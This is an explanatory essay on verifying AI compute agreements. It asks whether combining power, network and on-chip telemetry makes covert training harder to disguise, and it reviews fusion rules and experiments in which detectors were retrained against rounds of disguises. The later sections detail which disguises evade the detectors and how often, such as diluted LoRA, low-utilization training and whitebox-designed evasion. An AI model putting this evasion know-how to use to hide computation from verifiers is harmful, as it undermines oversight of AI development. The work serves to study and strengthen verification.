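# Whether combining power, network and on-chip signals makes AI training harder to disguise

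## The signals a training run leaves and who measures them

Compute verification is the practice of checking, from the outside, what work a data center's AI chips are doing. Proposed agreements, between states or between a company and its regulator, would limit training, the long computation that produces an AI model. They would still permit inference, in which a finished model answers requests, and on which much economic value and some critical services may by then depend. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes one such proposal, which would monitor, restrict or ban training above a set amount of computation while leaving inference free. Enforcing such a rule requires a way to distinguish training from inference.

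This is hard because the same chips do both jobs, and both come down to basic arithmetic, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator, who runs the chips, is also the party under suspicion. An outside verifier could check by reading the operator's code, but code and model weights are among the most sensitive things a company or government owns. The remaining option is to measure how the chips work without revealing what they work on, using the power they draw, the traffic between them and the readings they give about themselves. Each of these sources of measurements is called a channel. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds verification devices outside the chips in four of them. The monitoring regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider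 sufficient combines power and network measurements with inspectors, cameras, on-chip mechanisms and the re-running of declared work.

Scher and Thiergart are less confident in measurements of this kind. They expect that an operator could fool many of them, for instance by running training 20% slower so that it resembles inference, and they think a state could accept that slowdown. Here, a disguise is a change of this sort, and an evader is an operator who hides training. Fusion means reaching one verdict from several channels, in the hope that a disguise that works on one channel will fail on another. Whether it fails depends first on how a training run affects each channel.

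### One training step

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them in many thousands of nearly identical steps, each with four phases.

In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of data through the model, layer by layer, and measure the error in its predictions. This takes dense matrix arithmetic, so utilization and power are high, and memory fills with the intermediate results (activations) that the next phase needs. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate a gradient for every parameter, which is how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical constraint on any evader, since arithmetic uses energy however the software arranges it. Network traffic in these two phases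 depends on how the operator has divided the model. Where different servers hold different layers (pipeline parallelism), they pass activations forward and gradients back in small messages of constant size.

Then the chips exchange gradients. In large runs, many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips, process separate shares of the batch (data parallelism). The copies stay identical only if they all apply the same averaged gradients, so the chips compute that average together in an operation called an all-reduce. During this exchange, network traffic peaks, arithmetic drops off and every chip waits for the slowest one, so power falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, base a detector on this alternation between computing and communicating, which repeats about once a second in large runs. Their model of training power, adopted from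 research on grid stability, assumes that computing takes 55–80% of each step and that power drops by roughly 30% of its peak for the remainder. This rhythm, the run's cadence, is not perfectly regular, because overheating chips and congested links lengthen the steps for periods ranging from seconds to hours. Operators can also overlap the exchange with computation to save time, which should make the dip in power shallower.

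In the last step, the optimizer update, each chip changes its weights according to the averaged gradients. This takes little arithmetic per weight, but the chip has to read and rewrite every weight, along with the running averages of past gradients that most optimizers keep. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of the update, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-center AI chip, and found that this low-power interval distinguishes training more than any other feature. Because their chip trained alone and exchanged no gradients, the dip in their traces is the update, while the dip in the facility model of Kimpson and colleagues is the exchange. Either dip can be taken for "the power signature of training", but a disguise that removes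 one may not remove the other.

Unlike power, memory use is high and changes little over the run, because the weights, gradients and optimizer's averages stay in memory from one step to the next.

### Prefill and decode

Inference has no backward pass, gradients or weight updates. A request begins with prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together and stores intermediate results for each in a cache. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so utilization and power jump briefly. In decode, the model then writes its answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the layers for each. Each pass involves little arithmetic, but the chip still has to fetch the weights and the cache from memory, so utilization and power are lower than in prefill. The cache grows with the length of the exchange and empties when the request ends, though many serving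 systems reserve the space in advance, in which case measured total memory use barely changes.

Decode passes repeat too, but a busy server adds and drops requests at every pass, so the mix of work keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model decode as noise spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with short prefill pulses on top and no fixed rhythm. They based this assumption on how serving software schedules requests and had no power traces from a real facility with many chips. Gargiulo and Kulp took measurements on one real chip and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise the work.

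Training may also become harder to distinguish from inference even when no one is trying to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart note that future training could consist mostly of inference, with models generating the data that models then train on. The four-phase steps would fill only a small part of such a run.

### What travels between the chips

On paper, traffic is where training and inference differ most. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 8 chips that train it together, each holding a full copy, with gradients of 2 bytes each. One set of gradients comes to 14 GB. In a ring all-reduce, a common method, every chip cuts its gradients into 8 pieces of 1.75 GB. For 7 rounds each chip sends one piece to its neighbor in the ring, which adds its own values and passes the result on; at the end each chip holds one piece of the finished total. Another 7 rounds carry the finished pieces to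 everyone. Each chip has then sent 14 pieces:

$$2 \times \frac{7}{8} \times 14\ \text{GB} = 24.5\ \text{GB per step}$$

At one step a second, that is 24.5 GB leaving every chip every second, in bursts, for as long as the run lasts.

Inference needs far less communication between machines than training does, because requests don't depend on each other. Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, on pods of 128 chips. Training it with data parallelism moves about 131 GB/s in and out of each pod. Sending the same pod text for inference takes about 85 KB/s, roughly 1.5 million times less. Both figures are calculations, and the training figure assumes ordinary training methods. Published techniques let pods exchange gradients about 100 times less often and make them about 100 times smaller. If these savings multiply, which is a rough guess,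 training would need only 13.1 MB/s, still about 150 times the inference figure.

The contrast weakens when the operator splits each layer across several chips (tensor parallelism) because the model is too big for one chip or too slow on it. Each chip then holds only part of every intermediate result, so inference also has to run all-reduces, two per layer. Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, counted them for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, answering a 128-token prompt with 128 tokens. Prefill took 65 all-reduces of about 1 MB each, and decode took 8,255 of about 8 KB each. For 8 chips, their volume formula includes the same factor of 2 × 7/8 and gives about 0.24 GB per chip for this request. A hundred such requests a second would match the data volume of the training example.

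So a count of bytes inside a server may not separate training from inference at all. Inference still sends thousands of small messages while training sends a few enormous bursts, although a server that handles many requests together sends larger messages than the single requests in this test. The location of the traffic helps more, because operators have a strong reason to keep tensor-parallel inference inside one server. When Xu and colleagues stretched a 3-billion-parameter model from four chips in one server to eight chips in two, the time to complete a request rose from 0.21 to 1.52 seconds. Training should therefore stand out on the links between servers. However, mixture-of-experts models, which the study did not cover, send each token to a few specialized parts of the network and can put those parts on different servers, so even inference can produce heavy traffic between servers.

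### Three channels and their owners

| Channel | Place of measurement | Rate | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, at the board | Current probe around the supply cables of one chip | 10 million readings a second | Verifier |
| Power, at the rack or facility | Meter on the incoming supply | About 2 to 20 readings a second | Verifier |
| Network traffic | Tap on the links between servers, or in principle between chips | Every message, or a random sample | A device that both sides have vetted |
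| On-chip telemetry | Counters built into the chip | 1 reading a second | Operator, whose software reads them |

Power can be measured with a probe on the board or a meter further out. The probe isolates one chip and resolves events far shorter than a training step, but the verifier needs access to the inside of the server. Kimpson and colleagues think real agreements will rarely grant that access, so they design for the meter, which records only the combined draw of many chips and several jobs.

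On-chip telemetry provides the broadest set of measurements of the chip itself. Rahman and Tajdari use nine counters from NVIDIA's standard management library: processor and memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flow in each direction over the link to the host computer. Reading them causes no slowdown and exposes neither data nor weights. However, the readings pass through the operator's software, so they are only as reliable as whatever protects them on the way.

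Measuring network traffic requires a device inside the building. When a training run stays within one building, its chips exchange gradients over internal cables and switches (east-west traffic), and the gradients never reach the line to the outside world. That line carries north-south traffic, which is mostly encrypted and includes prompts and answers, incoming training data and perhaps a finished model on its way out. A run that spans several buildings also has to send its gradients, or a compressed form of them, across each building's boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything crossing the data center's boundary. The paper states that the device does not directly prevent hidden work, only the removal of its results, and it leaves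 taps on the internal network to a later paper.

### Rates, and what they leave out

A detector's detection rate is the share of training observations it flags, and its miss rate is the share it does not. Its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work it flags. A detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate is very informative alone.

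The length of an observation also matters. Kimpson and colleagues' detector catches at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulation at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but each result covers only five minutes. With 288 such windows in a day, an honest operator would set off about three alarms daily unless the verifier pools the windows before accusing anyone.

These figures also depend on the operator not trying to hide. An adaptive evader knows the detector and designs disguises to defeat it. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds. In each round, they designed disguises to exploit the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained the detector on the new examples. Accuracy on telemetry was 98.2% over the whole collection and 43–87% on the hardest disguises. To find out whether the detector could recognize unfamiliar disguises, they left one family of disguises at a time out of its training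 data and tested it on that family. These held-out disguises come closest to what a verifier would face.

### Traffic as a channel on its own

There appear to be no comparable figures for network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses network taps at length as one of six layers of verification, but mostly lists obstacles. Tapping the connections of individual chips would capture the most, but those connections carry terabytes per second through proprietary hardware that would have to be redesigned, some of it inside the same package as the chip. Links between servers carry around 100 GB/s and follow more open specifications, but tapping them would reveal less. A tap on one of these links would still fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to sample at random or analyze the data as they pass. Encryption between chips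 would hide the contents unless the operator shared the keys. The paper also calls it an unsolved problem to check from captured data that a cluster ran only what its operator declared.

That is a stricter test than telling training from inference, which might need only the sizes and times of messages. Baker and colleagues allow for such coarse classification, but only as a supplement, because it cannot show which model or data the operator used.

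The nearest thing to a measurement comes from fault diagnosis. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers do not disclose what they run. The method uses only network switch records, which list each flow's start time, source, destination, size and duration but not its contents. It groups chips that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers into one job. It treats pauses in the flow as the ends of steps. If the messages between two chips stay the same size, it classifies the pair as part of a pipeline, and if the sizes vary, as exchanging gradients. From one minute of records, the method recovered all 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips, which staff confirmed by hand. It classified every communicating pair correctly on five jobs of 1,024 chips, and reconstructed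 the timing of steps to within 0.3% in a separate job of that size.

Switch records alone can reveal an ordinary training run in detail, including the cadence that a power meter has to pick out of noise. But every job in those tests was training, so they give no false-alarm rate for inference, and none of the customers was hiding anything. The method also needs a map of which chips sit in which server, because traffic inside a server never reaches the switches. A platform owner already has that map, but a verifier would have to get it from the operator and check it. Of the three channels, network traffic shows the largest calculated gap between training and inference, but it is also the least tested.

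## The argument that an evader must defeat every channel at once

Each channel has its own weakness, and the argument for combining them is that an evader who fools one must still fool the rest. Rahman and Tajdari make this argument in a short passage on layered defense. If a verifier monitors the chip, the cluster and the facility, they write, an adversary "must evade all layers simultaneously", and the burdens of doing so add up. They conclude that the detection rates they measured with chip counters are a lower bound for a layered monitor.

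They did not build such a monitor. For support they cite O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), whose *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* came out of a workshop on building verification features into AI hardware. In the closest passage, which is about physical tampering, O'Gara and colleagues recommend layering several protections because an adversary is then less likely to get past all of them. That is plausible for someone breaking into a sealed server, who meets the barriers one after another. But someone disguising training changes how the computation runs, and every channel measures the result. One change might fool all the channels or only one, so the tampering argument doesn't automatically apply to disguised training.

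O'Gara and colleagues make two other points that relate more closely to monitoring. Metering several quantities on a chip would give redundant measurements, which lowers the risk from tampering with any one meter. They also say that protections that check and trigger each other are harder to attack, because an attacker can't take the system apart and study each piece alone. They give no detection rates or costs for either approach.

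Baker and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. The last three depend on people, who can reveal a violation however well the operator has disguised the computation. The technical layers also include re-running samples of declared work, which goes beyond telling training from inference. Their claim of independence therefore covers a much broader system than power, network and on-chip measurements of the same computation.

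### Four premises

The argument needs each channel to catch at least some disguises. A channel that catches none contributes only false alarms.

The argument also needs different disguises to defeat different channels. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) propose a similar design rule in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, where each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Rahman and Tajdari have some evidence of this kind from a desktop computer. Several of their disguises made the main processor work hard. A meter at the wall socket registered this work, but the AI chip's counters could not.

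The third premise is that one alarm is enough for the verifier to act. If the verifier waits for a second channel to confirm the first, an evader facing three channels needs to fool only two. Whether one alarm is enough depends on the action. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and a temporary shutdown of the chips. A single alarm could justify a request for clarification but fall far short of justifying a shutdown. Even requests become meaningless if there are too many of them, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that, for tamper alarms, a false-alert rate that is tiny for one chip can still disrupt a cluster of thousands.

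The argument also depends on the verifier being able to add channels without making the existing ones less sensitive. A detector usually produces a score, and the verifier chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, outputs a probability that the chip is training. At their standard setting, it caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. They suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would raise it to avoid wrongly flagging customers. Each added channel brings its own false alarms, so a verifier that can tolerate only a limited total has to raise the thresholds, which makes each channel less sensitive.

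### Three channels that fail independently

The numbers from here on are invented, to show how the premises interact. Suppose three channels each miss 10% of disguised training runs and wrongly flag 1% of permitted work, and the verifier responds to any alarm. If the channels fail independently, a run escapes only when all three miss it:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

So 0.1% of runs escape, a hundredth of what one channel would let through. Permitted work avoids a false alarm only if all three channels stay silent, so the total false-alarm rate is

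$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 0.0297$$

or about 2.97%. With one verdict every five minutes, an honest operator would set off eight or nine alarms a day instead of three.

To bring the total false-alarm rate back to 1%, the verifier has to hold each channel to a rate $a$ with $1-(1-a)^3 = 0.01$, which gives about 0.33%. This requires higher thresholds, so each channel misses more training, by an amount that depends on how much the scores of training and permitted work overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, each channel's miss rate rises from 10% to about 18.5%, and the joint miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.63%. The joint miss rate is still about 16 times lower than that of one channel with a 1% false-alarm rate. The earlier hundredfold gain was larger partly because it allowed three times as many false alarms.

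Independence between channels helps the verifier catch evaders, but it also raises the total false alarm rate. If the same unusual but permitted jobs set off all three channels, the total stays near 1%. It can never exceed 3%, even if each channel is set off by different jobs. Ideally, the channels would raise false alarms on the same permitted jobs but miss different disguised training runs.

### Misses that coincide

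Multiplying miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same calculation for computer programs written to back each other up, which implies that if two programs each fail once in a thousand times, the pair should fail once in a million. They think such claims are rarely, if ever, correct, and report that separately written programs often failed together in experiments. The pairs were still much more reliable on average than single programs. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical treatment of layered defenses, concludes that the more the failures depend on each other, the less well extra defenses substitute for better ones.

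Here is how this could happen with disguises. Suppose one disguise in ten is so good that every channel misses it 80% of the time, and each channel misses the other nine about 2.2% of the time. Each channel's average is unchanged, since $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.022 \approx 0.1$. A verifier who tested the channels one by one would again find a miss rate of 10% for each. Assume also that, for any given disguise, chance decides separately for each channel. The joint miss rate is then

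$$0.1 \times 0.8^3 + 0.9 \times 0.022^3 \approx 0.051$$

About 5.1% of runs escape, roughly 50 times the figure for independent channels, and nearly all of them use the one good disguise.

The general rule is easiest to see with two channels. Write $m_1(d)$ and $m_2(d)$ for the rates at which they miss disguise $d$. Averaged over disguises, the joint miss rate is

$$\overline{m_1 m_2} = \overline{m_1}\;\overline{m_2} + \mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

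The covariance measures whether the same disguises are hard to detect on both channels. It is positive if they tend to be, zero if difficulty on one channel is unrelated to difficulty on the other, and negative if each channel is strong where the other is weak. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer disguises than it would if the channels failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini stress this last case, and think designers should aim for channels whose failures never overlap, not just for independent ones.

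The figures so far are averages over disguises, as if the evader picked one at random. An evader who knows which disguise works best will use it every time and escape $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time. Baker and colleagues similarly assume, for verification as a whole, that a rational violator takes the route least likely to lead to discovery.

Miss rates can still be meaningful against someone who acts deliberately because, as Littlewood and Strigini argue, deliberate attacks leave both sides uncertain. The attacker has incomplete knowledge of the system, and the defender doesn't know what the attacker will try. In the example, 5.1% is the miss rate a verifier would expect if all ten disguises were equally likely, and 51% is the miss rate against an evader who has found the weak spot. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how much the evader can learn by experimenting with a copy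 of the monitor, and a state that owns the same chips could build a fairly good copy.

In a third invented case, the power meter, the network tap and the on-chip telemetry each miss a different tenth of disguises 80% of the time. Each channel misses the other disguises 2.2% of the time, as before.

| Invented case | Average miss rate of each channel | Joint miss rate, disguise drawn at random | Joint miss rate, evader's best disguise |
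|---|---|---|---|
| All disguises equally hard | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One shared blind spot | 10% | 5.1% | 51% |
| A separate blind spot per channel | 10% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Testing the channels one at a time would give the same 10% in all three cases, but the evader's best chance of escape ranges from 0.04% to 51%. A verifier can tell which case applies only by testing the same disguises on all the channels at once and recording which disguises each channel misses.

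Even if the channels have separate blind spots, the evader could try to use all three disguises together. If the disguises don't interfere with each other, the chance of escape goes back up to 51%. But the evader must then maintain three disguises instead of one, so Rahman and Tajdari's point about cumulative costs applies.

### What "harder to disguise" means

A detection rate alone can't show whether combining channels makes training harder to disguise, because the evader chooses the disguise and pays for it. Research on spam filters has a better measure, the minimal adversarial cost, which Lowd and Meek introduced in 2005 and *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) adopts. Each change to a spam message is scored by how much it hurts the spammer. Rewording a sentence hurts little, while removing the link that the message exists to deliver hurts a lot. The minimal adversarial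 cost is the lowest score of any altered message that the filter lets through. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) uses this cost to measure a model's security, with a higher cost meaning a more secure model.

For a monitor that detects only some of the runs that use a given disguise, the definition needs one more number, the highest detection rate $p$ that the evader will accept. The cost of disguise is then

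$$C(p) = \min \{\, \text{cost}(d) \;:\; \text{detection rate}(d) \le p \,\}$$

where $d$ ranges over all the disguises available. The cost has two parts: the speed that the disguise loses (its throughput cost) and the extra computation it needs to reach the same model quality (its learning cost). Combining channels makes training harder to disguise if it raises $C(p)$. Some of the research on power already reports costs of this kind. Kimpson and colleagues estimate what an operator would have to pay to defeat their detector, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that each of the disguises they tested carries a performance penalty.

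The value of $p$ should refer to the whole run, since training takes weeks or months and the verifier gets many chances to detect it. If the outcome in each five-minute window is independent, the disguise that escapes 51% of the time gets through ten windows in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so the verifier would probably catch it within the hour. Permitted work would also set off at least one false alarm in those ten windows about 26% of the time. If instead the disguise works or fails for the whole run, perhaps because it suits one size of model and not another, checking ten windows reveals no more than checking one.

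The definition also makes it possible to check the claim that costs add up. Suppose the verifier acts on any alarm and leaves each channel's threshold alone. A disguise that gets past the combined monitor must then get past each channel, so it costs at least as much as the cheapest disguise for the hardest single channel:

$$C_{\text{all}}(p) \ge \max_i C_i(p)$$

The logic guarantees only this maximum. The stronger claim, that the losses add up, requires every channel to need a separate disguise. Scher and Thiergart give the example of running training 20% slower. If the slowdown hid training only from the power meter, and a second disguise that slowed training by another 20% hid it from the network tap, the evader would be left with $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of normal speed. But slower training changes the power draw, the traffic and the chip's readings. If that one change hid training from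 every channel, the evader would lose only 20% of normal speed, however many channels there were. The total loss could also exceed the sum if hiding one signal made another more conspicuous.

The benefit of combining channels is also limited. Baker and colleagues divide verification into subgoals, such as checking that declared data centers do no undeclared work and that no secret data centers exist. They judge a verification system by its weakest subgoal, because an evader has to defeat only one. Combining channels in a declared data center does not help find a secret one. Once disguising training in a declared data center costs more than building a secret one, making the disguise even harder gains the verifier nothing.

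### How an extra channel can help the evader

If thresholds are fixed and the verifier acts on any alarm, a new channel can't help the evader. It can only add alarms, so every disguise is at least as likely to set one off as before. Some disguises may become too risky to use. The evader then has to pick the cheapest disguise from the same list or a shorter one, so $C(p)$ stays the same or goes up.

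This changes when the verifier has a fixed budget of false alarms. Suppose a verifier has one channel with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it catches a certain disguise half the time. The verifier then adds two channels that cannot detect this disguise, and splits the 1% equally among the three. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the first channel's stricter threshold cuts its detection rate to about 35%, and random alarms from the other two add less than half a percentage point. An evader who will accept a detection rate of up to 40% can now use this disguise. If it is the cheapest one that meets that limit, adding the channels has lowered the cost of disguise.

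The verifier can limit this damage by dividing the budget unequally. If they add one new channel and give it a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, leaving 0.9% for the old one, the old channel's detection rate for the same disguise falls only from 50% to about 48%. A verifier can also ignore a channel by giving it none of the budget. In this sense Rahman and Tajdari are right that more measurements can't lower what the best possible monitor achieves. But that applies to a verifier who divides the budget well, which requires knowing which disguises each channel catches.

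Gargiulo and Kulp use a version of the unequal split within a single channel. Their classifier first sorts power recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. A second test then checks the recordings labeled as inference for a dip typical of training, and relabels any that have one. They set its threshold so that it relabeled none of the genuine inference or non-AI recordings. On their data, the second test could therefore add detections without adding false alarms or changing the classifier's own threshold. It might still raise false alarms in a data center whose customers run work that wasn't in those recordings, but the approach makes sense for any channel that a verifier adds late.

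### Any alarm, all alarms or a combined score

An evader must defeat every channel only if the verifier acts on any single alarm. Engineers have compared this rule with others for decades in networks of sensors that report to a central point, and *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) surveys these rules. Under the any-alarm rule (OR), the system responds if at least one sensor raises an alarm. Under the all-alarms rule (AND), it responds only if every sensor does. Intermediate rules require some minimum number of alarms, such as a majority.

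The all-alarms rule reverses the argument for combining channels, because an evader needs to fool only one of them. With the original three independent channels, the monitor would miss $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$ of runs, more than any channel alone. But false alarms would fall to one in a million, because all three channels would rarely raise one together. The verifier could therefore lower the thresholds until each channel flagged about 21.5% of permitted work and still keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%.

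These rules all reduce each channel's reading to yes or no, which discards the difference between a score just below the threshold and one far below it. A likelihood-ratio rule keeps the scores. For each set of readings, it computes how probable they would be if the chips were training, divides this by how probable they would be under permitted work, and responds if the ratio is high enough. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) gives the standard result that no other rule has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. However, as *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* notes, this holds only when the verifier knows how the readings are distributed in both cases. To know this for disguised training, the verifier would have to know which disguise was used.

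The table compares the rules on two invented disguises, keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% and the same bell-curve assumption. The first, the one from the shared blind spot, leaves a faint trace on all three channels, each of which alone would miss it 80% of the time. The second leaves a clear trace on one channel, which alone would miss it 10% of the time, and no trace on the other two.

| Rule | Missed: faint trace on all three channels | Missed: clear trace on one channel |
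|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 71% | 18% |
| All alarms | 57% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio designed for the faint trace | 40% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio designed for the clear trace | 80% | 10% |

The any-alarm rule works as its supporters expect against the disguise that one channel detects well. It helps little against the faint trace, where three channels miss 71% and one alone would miss 80%. Adding the three scores, which is equivalent here to using the likelihood ratio designed for the faint trace, lowers the miss rate to 40%, because three pieces of weak evidence together are fairly strong. Combining measurements can therefore catch a disguise that would pass each channel separately, a benefit that the argument about "defeating every channel" leaves out.

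But each likelihood-ratio rule does badly on the disguise it was not designed for, and an adaptive evader will choose that one. A verifier could design the rule for a mixture of expected disguises, which would improve its worst-case performance but weaken its best-case performance. With these numbers, the simple sum has the lowest worst-case miss rate of the four rules, at 60%. That ranking depends on how clear a trace the second disguise leaves. If the one channel that registers this disguise missed it 30% of the time instead of 10%, the simple sum would miss it about 75% of the time, and the any-alarm rule would have the lowest worst-case miss rate, at 71%.

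Setting the threshold for any of these rules also requires knowing how the channels' errors are related. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) analyzes this for radio receivers that vote on whether a frequency is in use. The right number of votes depends on how good the receivers are, how strongly their decisions correlate, and the limit on false alarms. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* adds two points that would apply in a data center. The number of alarms required has to change with the number of reports that arrive, so a verifier needs a rule for when a network tap is out of service. Also, several decisions derived from one sensor count as repetitions, not as additional independent sensors, so three alarms computed from the same power reading are evidence from only one channel.

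## Monitors that already combine several signals

In two experiments, researchers built a detector that reads several signals at once and then tried to fool it. All the signals came from sensors built into the chips, so neither experiment combined on-chip telemetry with readings from a power meter or a network tap. The experiments are still the closest tests so far of whether extra measurements make training harder to disguise.

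### Nine readings, one detector

In the larger experiment, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip), from a laptop chip to the data-center B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Of these runs, 867 were training, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were either idle chips or other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The recordings cover about 117 GPU-hours, with nine readings from each GPU every second.

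The detector calculates 166 features from each window of readings, typically 30 seconds long. Most are simple statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings, such as the average and the spread. Others measure how regularly power, utilization and memory use repeat. A few combine two readings, such as power divided by utilization.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window using the combined measurements, rather than separate alarms from each signal. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest turns the trees' results into a probability. One tree might test power, then memory, then clock speed, so the detector can learn that a certain power pattern is suspicious only alongside a certain pattern of memory use.

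Two forests work in sequence. The first separates AI work from everything else and uses all the features, because absolute levels of memory and power help make that distinction. The second separates training from inference using only shapes and rhythms, so an evader can't pass simply by matching the power level of a chip running inference. Levels would also be a poor guide at this stage, because about a third of the 286 non-training settings that Rahman and Tajdari tried have the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training.

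The detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly. The runs were divided into five groups, and the detector was tested on each group after training on the other four. All windows from a run stayed in the same group, so the detector was never tested on a run it had trained on. But it could train on other runs of the same disguise, so the 98.2% applies to a verifier who already has examples of the disguises in use.

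### Known disguises and new ones

The five rounds of disguise and retraining produced 20 families of disguise. For each round, the table compares three versions of the detector: the one in use when the new disguises arrived, one retrained with examples of the disguise being tested, and one retrained without them.

| Round | Disguises introduced | Detection rate before retraining | After retraining, disguise held out | After retraining, disguise included |
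|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered chip utilization | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with or presented as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Training spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% | 100% |
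| 5 | Designed from the detector's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

The last column shows that every disguise left some trace in the nine readings that the detector could learn to recognize from labeled examples, so none of them made training indistinguishable from permitted work. But the verifier would have to get those examples without the evader's help, and the evader has every reason to switch to a disguise the verifier has not thought of.

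The held-out column is therefore the better guide. The detector caught an average of 95.2% of held-out disguises across the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the two families from round 5 included. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the held-out average, but that is the accuracy over the whole collection. These averages weight every family equally, whereas an evader would choose the family the detector catches least often. The detector caught fewer than 90% of disguises in five of the 20 families, and only 42.6% in the worst one.

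That worst family is diluted LoRA, designed with knowledge of the detector. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the rest unchanged, which makes the weight update very short. Dilution means running inference before and after the update. LoRA adapts an existing model and gives the operator less freedom than training all the weights, so it may matter less to an agreement that limits the training of large new models. The other round-5 family trains all the weights, and the detector caught 87.4% of it when it was held out. The most successful disguise from the first four rounds was training at low utilization, and the detector caught 59.1% of it when it was held out. This disguise required no access to the detector's internals, but a mostly idle chip trains slowly.

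Even the held-out test may overstate how well the detector works. When Rahman and Tajdari held out a disguise from round 3, the detector still trained on the other disguises from that round, which rest on similar ideas, and it caught 87–100%. The round 2 detector, which had not trained on any round 3 disguises, caught only 48–57% of the same disguises. The lower figure seems closer to the rate a verifier would achieve when first facing a new kind of disguise. However, Rahman and Tajdari designed these disguises specifically to exploit the round 2 detector, which a real evader could do only with a good idea of how it works.

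New hardware caused far less trouble than new disguises. When they left out one GPU model at a time and trained on the other eight, accuracy on the missing model was always above 99%. Gargiulo and Kulp, using a single current probe, also found new disguises harder to handle than new AI models. Their detector caught 86–100% of diluted LoRA on AI models it had not been trained on when the disguise was familiar, but only 48–88% when the disguise was new.

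### How much the evader knows

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the detector. A forum reply, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* (2026), argues that mutually distrustful states would each want to inspect the detector before agreeing to it, so the evader would know how it works without stealing anything. The reply therefore treats the 43–87% from round 5 as the normal case.

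The reply seems right for a treaty between rivals. A cloud company that watches its customers can keep its detector secret, but a state that accepts monitoring will probably insist on knowing what could trigger an accusation. The reply suggests a partial remedy: publish the method but keep secret when the verifier measures and which samples it takes. An evader would then know how the detector works but not when to hide the training. The remedy would help less against a disguise that runs continuously, and neither experiment tested it.

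Rahman and Tajdari's results also leave open whether further rounds would make the detector more resistant to an evader with inside knowledge, or whether such an evader would always escape detection. After one round of retraining, the detector caught every round-5 disguise it had seen, but nobody then designed a new disguise against the retrained detector.

They also did not measure how much each disguise slows training. They argue that diluting training or padding it with idle time would be uneconomical for the largest runs, which is plausible but unmeasured. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown for their four disguises and found that training ran 28–69% slower than ordinary training of the full model. Without such figures for the 20 families, we can tell from the detection rates which disguises work, but not how much more an evader has to slow training when the verifier has nine readings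 instead of one.

### Whether the combination deserves the credit

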